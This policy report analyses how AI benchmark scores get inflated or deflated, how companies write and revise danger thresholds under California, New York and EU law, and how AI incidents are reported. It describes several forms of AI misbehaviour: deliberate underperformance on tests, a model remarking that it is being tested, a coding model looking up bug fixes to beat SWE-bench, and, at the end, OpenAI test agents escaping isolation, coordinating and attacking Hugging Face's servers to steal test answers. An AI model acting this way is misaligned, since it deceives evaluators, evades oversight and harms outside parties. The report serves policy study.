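| 5 | 73.8% |
| 10 | 75.0% |
| 20 | 76.0% |

Running the test repeatedly does not improve the model. Yet a rival with a true ability of 73%, tested once, would usually appear weaker than this model does with its best score from ten runs. Requiring the developer to test the model once more and publish whatever score came out would correct this, because the expected score would return to 70%. A longer test would also help. With 5,000 questions, the best of ten runs would average only 71%.

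Real tests are often short enough for this to matter. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on GPQA Diamond with a gpt-oss model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and scores varied about as much when it changed nothing. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents respect limits on their authority, the researchers reran a tenth of their results. No overall score moved by more than 1.33 points, but the top two models swapped places.

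Developers can also allow several attempts at each question and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds, which has a larger effect. The model in the example would go from 70% to 91% with two attempts per question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in each of two runs on the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, but not the same six. It solved eight, or 17%, across the two runs combined. Either figure is a fair measure if the developer gives the number of attempts with it.

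### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate a score for each model with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates strength from wins and losses while allowing for the opponents' strength. By April 2025, investors were using the resulting rankings to judge billions of dollars of investment, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

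In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. In a sample of contests collected between January and March 2025, the team identified ten private versions from Google. Meta had 27 in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. The team saw none from academic labs.

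In the Llama 4 episode, Meta also chose which version of the model to have ranked. The Llama 4 Maverick that it promoted with a high Arena ranking in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one customers could use. A regulator who relied on the ranking would have learned little about the model that people were running.

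To measure the value of private testing, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulations of the benefit are less convincing, because they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

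LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that the size of the simulated gain came from a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily. They estimated that a company gains about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. They also said that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error, that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could use it, capacity permitting. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

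The operators are right about the margin of error, but that does not answer the objection, because a company that may keep the higher of two scores benefits even when the two copies differ only by chance. The argument about new votes is stronger, because new votes work like the fresh run in the earlier example, but they arrive late. LMArena had been listing a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes since the start of testing, so its first public score, which a company announces on release day, could include the votes that had led the company to choose that version. The operators promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 votes from after the release, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing any score and a public limit of perhaps three private versions at a time.

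They also found that companies had unequal access to the site's data. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A company can use such data to train a model to please the site's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not apply to its own site. The result does show that training on this kind of data can more than double a score on similar questions, but the researchers saw little benefit on other tasks.

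### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Companies can also pay for the benchmark itself. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, and OpenAI's o3 model soon set a record on it. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned only then that OpenAI had funded the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

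In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the FrontierMath material. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

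Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes the later arrangement. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers, and to 28 of the 48 in the fourth and hardest. With the rest held out, Epoch AI could check whether OpenAI's models did better on the problems that the company could see. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

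| Model and tiers | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained these models on the solutions, they should have done better on the problems in the middle column than on the held-out ones. In Tier 4, the hardest, they did much worse, though neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. The held-out problems may have been easier, and Tier 4 has only 20 of them, so each is worth five percentage points. Still, the results give no sign that OpenAI broke its promise. They also show why the holdout is useful, since without it people would have had to take the company's word.

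The benchmark contained errors even though it was independent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A regulator that had tied a threshold to the old version would have had to recalculate that threshold.

### Developers' scores and independent reruns

Donahue's project is the broadest attempt in 2026 to measure how far developers' scores exceed those of independent evaluators. He found 194 pairs of scores that passed his checks, in which a developer and an independent evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were higher by 5.0 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

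This average may be unreliable. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists the project's weaknesses, including that only 15 benchmarks had enough data and that an AI model made many of the matches. The project's own audit found 27 problems with its methods. The same page describes an example with a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0 unless a few very large gaps raise it. Those gaps might come from differences in scaffold or thinking budget that the checks missed.

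Epoch AI found much less inflation when it compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight leading models from 2023 to 2025. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch AI reported 84.5%, while Meta reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and Epoch AI reported 67%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Each comparison is a weak test on its own, because most of the models' scores could have been inflated by four or five points without the difference reaching significance. But the average gap was only about 0.7 points, and two of the eight developers' scores were lower than Epoch AI's.

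The two findings are compatible if inflation depends on how much of the test setup can be adjusted. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions and no tools, so there is little to adjust. A programming test with a scaffold has many more settings, and more can go wrong. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how the model IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained the later fixes for the bugs, and the model looked them up. An outside developer noticed this only after the score had attracted attention for several days.

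*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling every published score with who reported it and whether anyone else has reported it too. This would take little effort, and an official could see at once which scores only the developer has reported. The label would not show how many runs the developer had discarded.

### Reasons to score low

Customers and investors reward high scores, so the usual worry is that developers will inflate them. The incentive reverses when a high score brings legal duties. A developer that contests its classification has to persuade the European Commission that its model is weaker than the leading ones. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability can also spare a company the safeguards that its own safety framework would require.

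Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, show what a legal threshold based on scores might look like. Their study, which they wrote for the Commission's research service, combines the results of four benchmarks into one number:

S = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25.

The variable *a* is the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge; *b* is the share on GPQA Diamond; *c* is the share on the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH; and *d* is the share on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences among models. A model has high-impact capabilities if its *S* is at least as high as a reference model's. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o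 as an example reference model, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

A model that scored 72%, 50%, 50% and 90% on the four tests would have an S of 1.19 and exceed the threshold. If it scored 43% instead of 50% on GPQA Diamond, a difference of 14 questions, S would be 0.96 and the model would fall below the threshold. Chance alone can produce a gap nearly as large between single runs, which is one reason the study would average three runs of this test.

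Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that some developers might deliberately make their models underperform on tests. They would prescribe exactly how to run each test, forbid training on the questions to raise or lower the score, and use the regulator's score if the regulator got a substantially better one by the same method. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage underperformance, since a low score makes a model look weak to customers. This argument is good for tests of general ability but much weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, because few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens.

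The choice of tests would also need regular review. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend one every six months, and their longer list of suitable benchmarks includes part of SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop using that benchmark because test material had entered models' training data. Such contamination raises scores even when developers don't intend to cheat.

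Testers can also get low scores by accident. Epoch AI's work on benchmarking suggests that under-elicitation, or testing a model without bringing out all it can do, is common. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on one agent benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and a standard one. Some hosting companies returned empty or incomplete answers, which count as failures. None of this shows that a developer has deliberately under-elicited a model for a regulator, and Hobbhahn and colleagues offer no example of it. But a regulator that received a low score would find it hard to tell whether the model was weak or the test was poor.

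Benchmark scores may also be less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested. In April 2026, Meta published a safety report on its Muse Spark model. According to Kili Technology, a company that sells training data, 19.8% of the model's samples from public benchmarks included a remark that it was probably being tested, compared with only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal evaluations. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had not seen a higher rate in any model. Such remarks give regulators a reason to prefer tests that no developer has published, especially for dangerous abilities, where a misleadingly low score would do the most harm. However, they do not prove that the model then behaved differently, and a model may recognise a public benchmark simply because its training included similar questions.

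## Danger thresholds written by the company and enforced by law

A test of a dangerous ability has consequences only if a document specifies what must happen at a given result. That document is usually the developer's own safety framework, which lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and the precautions it will take. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger precautions begin. Developers first published these frameworks as voluntary promises. California now requires the largest developers to have one and can punish them for breaking it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for something similar. Companies still write their own thresholds under both the California law and the EU code.

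### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious a breach is and how long it lasts, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The statute lists subjects the framework must cover, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes several of them. A developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". It must review its assessments before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally". It must also explain how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer must review the framework every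 year and publish any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions.

The state's Attorney General can therefore ask whether the framework covers the required subjects and whether the company followed it and told the truth about it. The law sets no official danger level to compare with the company's own. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that a developer basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed.

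The EU's code lets signatories "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" and set their own criteria for accepting a risk. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can use this freedom only to decide how strictly to treat a model the AI Act covers, not whether the Act covers it. The European Commission can also test models itself, whereas Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in the California law.

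Companies also have some say over which of their promises the law will enforce. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary that the EU code requires. Its better-known *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, which may go further than the law. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents and calls its main policy voluntary. A company could therefore break a promise in its best-known framework without necessarily breaking the law.

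The choice of document matters because the Preparedness Framework is easier to enforce than the Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework lists specific safeguards beside each threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework uses much the same thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its tables give only descriptions and examples. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had failed to make such a judgment.

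### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has a threshold for the automation of research but for now tests only AI research, because faster AI progress could bring all the other dangers closer. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It is also crossed if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that automation has probably helped cause.

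Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by g, an accelerated year must multiply it by g². In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple their compute and make their methods three times as efficient each year, a ninefold gain. The threshold would then require an 81-fold gain in one year.

The baseline for comparison is how fast AI would progress without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic uses both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

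If other sources of progress slowed to half their normal pace and AI tools then doubled that pace, overall progress would look normal. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but a threshold for automated research can therefore remain uncrossed while AI does a large share of the research.

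For evidence on the first route, Anthropic uses a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz's review of the company's August report, gives a score of 62.8% for Anthropic's most capable internal model, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, which three more gains of that size would exceed. On the second route, Anthropic believes AI is already speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of two.

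Anthropic's experts draft the risk assessment, and other staff comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. Their decision then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The company needs approval from these two bodies only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

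The policy requires a full external review only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public report leaves out important information. If Anthropic concludes that no model has crossed it, the policy therefore does not require outsiders to check that conclusion. The trust can still request a review but had not done so for the August report, although METR has since assessed the pace of research at Anthropic.

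Crossing a threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and analyse the logs with AI, examine its models for misalignment (aims or behaviour that their developer did not intend), and publish the results with outside review. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

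### OpenAI's threshold for the same danger

If a model crosses OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, called Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model crosses this threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

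If AI tripled the pace of progress for a year, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold and OpenAI would not have. If AI multiplied the pace by six, OpenAI would have to stop, while Anthropic would have to carry out its list of precautions.

The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how many months "several" means. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked danger in the GPT-5.5 safety report that no outside evaluator had tested. The post proposes a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. That threshold would be much easier to enforce, though evaluators would first need enough two-month tasks to test models on.

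OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Models that reach it require stronger security. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High based on two internal tests, one of which has only 20 past research problems.

### From saturated tests to a staff survey

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, called AI R&D-4. A model would reach it if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic then had to meet a set level of security and write a case that identified the main risks from misaligned models and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

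Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, scored so high on most of the automated tests that they were not useful for showing that it was below the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the results from the company's system card, the safety report published with a model. One test required the model to make low-level code run faster. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, and the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools. On a hard set of 45 programming problems, it solved 21.24 on average, just below the threshold of half.

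Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Initially, eleven had said this was unlikely, three had said it was likely with better tools, and two had said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had given the higher answers and found that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection.

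Some of the five had given inconsistent answers, so there was reason to ask them again, but asking only those five could only lower the count. The question was also too weak, as Mowshowitz points out, because employees were asked whether a replacement was more likely than not. To rule out a danger, a company needs to know that its probability is low. If all 16 employees had put the chance of a replacement at 30%, the survey would still have found nobody who thought it more likely than not.

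Peter Barnett of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the decision "totally against the spirit" of the original policy. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic had failed to honour that spirit, but accepted that the model was probably close to the threshold and not over it.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem on 10 February, writing in its log of policy updates (2026) that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway, which was at least part of what crossing the threshold would have required. Its tests for advanced biological weapons had run into the same difficulty. The automated tests were largely saturated, and in a trial, people with access to the model did about twice as well as those without it. Anthropic still ruled out the next threshold, partly because experts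 did not broadly judge any single plan likely to succeed.

### Changes of wording in 2025 and 2026

Two weeks after that admission, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. This was the largest of several revisions by the two companies:

| Date | Change | Company's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic splits its AI research threshold in two and no longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels | More precise thresholds, less notice of tests |
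| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI tracks self-improvement separately and moves long-range autonomy to a research category | The risks differ, and those from autonomy are less well understood | Firmer duties for one, looser for the other |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic exempts theft by sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Few employees could steal a model, and the main risk lies elsewhere | Relaxes a duty |
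| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do | A developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones set the pace | Relaxes a duty, adds regular reports |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic specifies that "doubling" refers to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording unclear | Clearer, harder to cross |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons around replacing scarce experts | A closer match to the threat | Clearer, probably narrower |
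| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic specifies that AI merely offsetting a slowdown is not a crossing | The threshold is meant to detect runaway progress | Clearer, harder to cross |

The May 2025 change looks most like a company relaxing a duty as its model came close to triggering it. Anthropic first applied the security standard eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its reasoning was still plausible, because the biological threat it had in mind involved many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft of the model.

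The rewrite of February 2026 matters more because crossing a threshold now obliges the company to do less. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the new policy, it promises to hold back a model that crosses the research threshold only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considered the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In return, Anthropic now gives the public more information by publishing a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover misalignment in all its publicly deployed models, whether or not any of them has crossed a threshold.

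The three later changes in the table corrected loose wording, but each also ruled out a reading under which a model could have crossed the threshold sooner. The July change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, which used the new wording. An honest attempt to define runaway progress could have produced the same pattern, and Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic could help outsiders judge the changes by assessing its models against both the old and the new wording in the first report after each one.

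Mowshowitz expects a leading developer to change its threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it. He thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. His view is somewhat reassuring about the companies' judgment, but it implies that a law enforcing the wording of their thresholds would have little effect.

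Not every revision makes regulation easier for the company. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards.

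### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of California's approach came roughly a month after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests.

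The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, out of concern that such a model might get around the company's own controls. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI defended itself by saying that its own text was ambiguous. It wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" this, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

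The framework mentions that combination in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's summary from April 2025, concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the safeguards for large-scale internal use. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said after reading the documents that they did not look ambiguous to him. The plain wording supports the complaint, but OpenAI's interpretation is plausible because the framework's reason for the safeguard is weaker if the model cannot act alone for long.

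Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the company had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgment. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage cyber operations, run by the security company Irregular.

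OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had seen no evidence of it. If it had been equally cautious about both, the safeguards would have applied under either interpretation. OpenAI concedes in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would have been inadequate for a formal safeguards report. The legal question therefore depends largely on who gets to interpret the framework.

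In Nolan's account, California's Attorney General has not publicly answered that question. A representative said only that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53, which a similar complaint today would also have to address.

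### "Extensively" and "material"

Some of the laws' own terms are no clearer than OpenAI's framework. Kwon and Casper studied how the rules in California, New York and the EU apply to models that a company uses only internally. Both state laws refer to using a model "extensively", but neither defines the word. It might depend on how long or how much employees use the model, how closely it is connected to other systems, or how much the company relies on its output. Suppose 100 of a company's 5,000 employees use an unreleased model, and it writes most of the code for training its successor. The company could call that limited use because only 2% of its staff use the model.

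The EU's code requires a new assessment when a model changes materially, and the developer judges whether it has. Suppose a developer treats any update that improves a model by less than 5% as immaterial. Twenty updates of 4% each would multiply performance by 1.04²⁰, or about 2.2, and none would count as material. The American laws limit such drift by requiring confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But the regulator does not receive the test data behind them, and Kwon and Casper find that neither state has a way to check the summaries.

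European officials may see even less of a model that a company uses only internally. The code requires a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market. For an internal model, officials would mainly have the general description in the company's framework. They can request more, but only if they know the model exists. New York requires large developers to register, so the state knows which companies to ask but not which models to ask about. California has no register, though it protects employees who report risks.

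Clearer definitions would have drawbacks too. Kwon and Casper warn that a strict line between research and use could burden ordinary experiments, while a lenient one would create loopholes. Legislators could still reduce the uncertainty by naming a few measures, such as the number of employees or the amount of computation, any one of which would be enough to establish extensive use.

### The case for company-written thresholds

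Anthropic's experience with its tests supports leaving some of the definitions to developers. If California had written those tests into law in 2025, many of them could no longer have shown by early 2026 whether a model was below the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic had stopped specifying them in advance because the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one, and a legislature would be even slower. Coglianese and Lazer saw the same advantage in letting firms in other industries write their own plans.

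Published promises also give outsiders something to enforce. Before SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI of breaking its word, but it could not have cited this law's requirement that OpenAI keep it. Even an unresolved complaint may make companies word their promises more carefully.

Companies may also promise less, because weakening a framework is a cheaper way to avoid breaking it than improving safeguards. The research organisation GovAI considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that companies will not follow. But GovAI also warns in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other developers may use Anthropic's rewrite of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

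Anthropic does not want companies to set their own standards indefinitely. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A smaller change would leave the drafting to companies but limit when a revision takes effect. The state could hold a developer to the framework in force when it began training a model, and apply any weaker version only to models it starts training later. A company could still correct a bad threshold, but not for a model already close to crossing it.

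## What counts as a reportable AI incident

Incident reporting deals with events that have already happened, unlike safety frameworks, which describe what a company will do about dangers it foresees. A legislature defines what counts as a reportable incident, but the company still decides first whether an event fits the definition. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California's emergency office concluded that the state's AI safety law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

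### The definitions in California, the EU and New York

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
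2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

Only the clause on deception can apply before any harm occurs. Even then, the developer has to link the event to a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The California Assembly committee's analysis records that amendments to the bill had narrowed some types of incident to cases of actual harm.

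A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may amend its report when it learns more, but it does not have to.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't require catastrophic harm or a loss of control over the model. Developers of systemic-risk models must report such incidents without undue delay.

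The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines that run from when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. Signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category expressly includes cyberattacks, which the Act's definition does not mention. Signatories also promise an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

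New York's legislature first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident than California's. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) pointed out that the New York bill, the RAISE Act, covered potential harm, while California had narrowed its rules on reporting hacks. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul later replaced New York's definition with categories much like California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

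| | California | EU Act and code | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | Death, injury or catastrophe; none for deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Much like California |
| Exclusion for testing | Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | Research and testing before release, except tests in real-world conditions | Much like California |
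| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's role | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
| Who judges first | The developer | The developer | The developer |

In California, a developer that reports an incident must explain why the event qualifies. If it decides that an event does not qualify, it doesn't have to file a report or explain its decision. Similarly, a developer that estimates its training compute to be slightly below the EU threshold does not send the Commission its calculation. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the emergency office only has to review reports from developers. Outside evaluators may know more than the public, but they are not protected from retaliation if they report an incident, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

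Companies' internal rules for classifying incidents are mostly private. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI described having "escalation thresholds" and staff on call, but the institute found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, Mission Local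 reports. They were trying to steal the answers to the test.

OpenAI detected irregular activity as early as May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious behaviour on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI dates the incident itself to 7–13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, then announced the breach on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the login details its agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

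OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, a day after disclosing that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted on a public website. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI gave more detail at a security conference on 5 August and published a technical report on 26 August. By then it had also described access to other third parties' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

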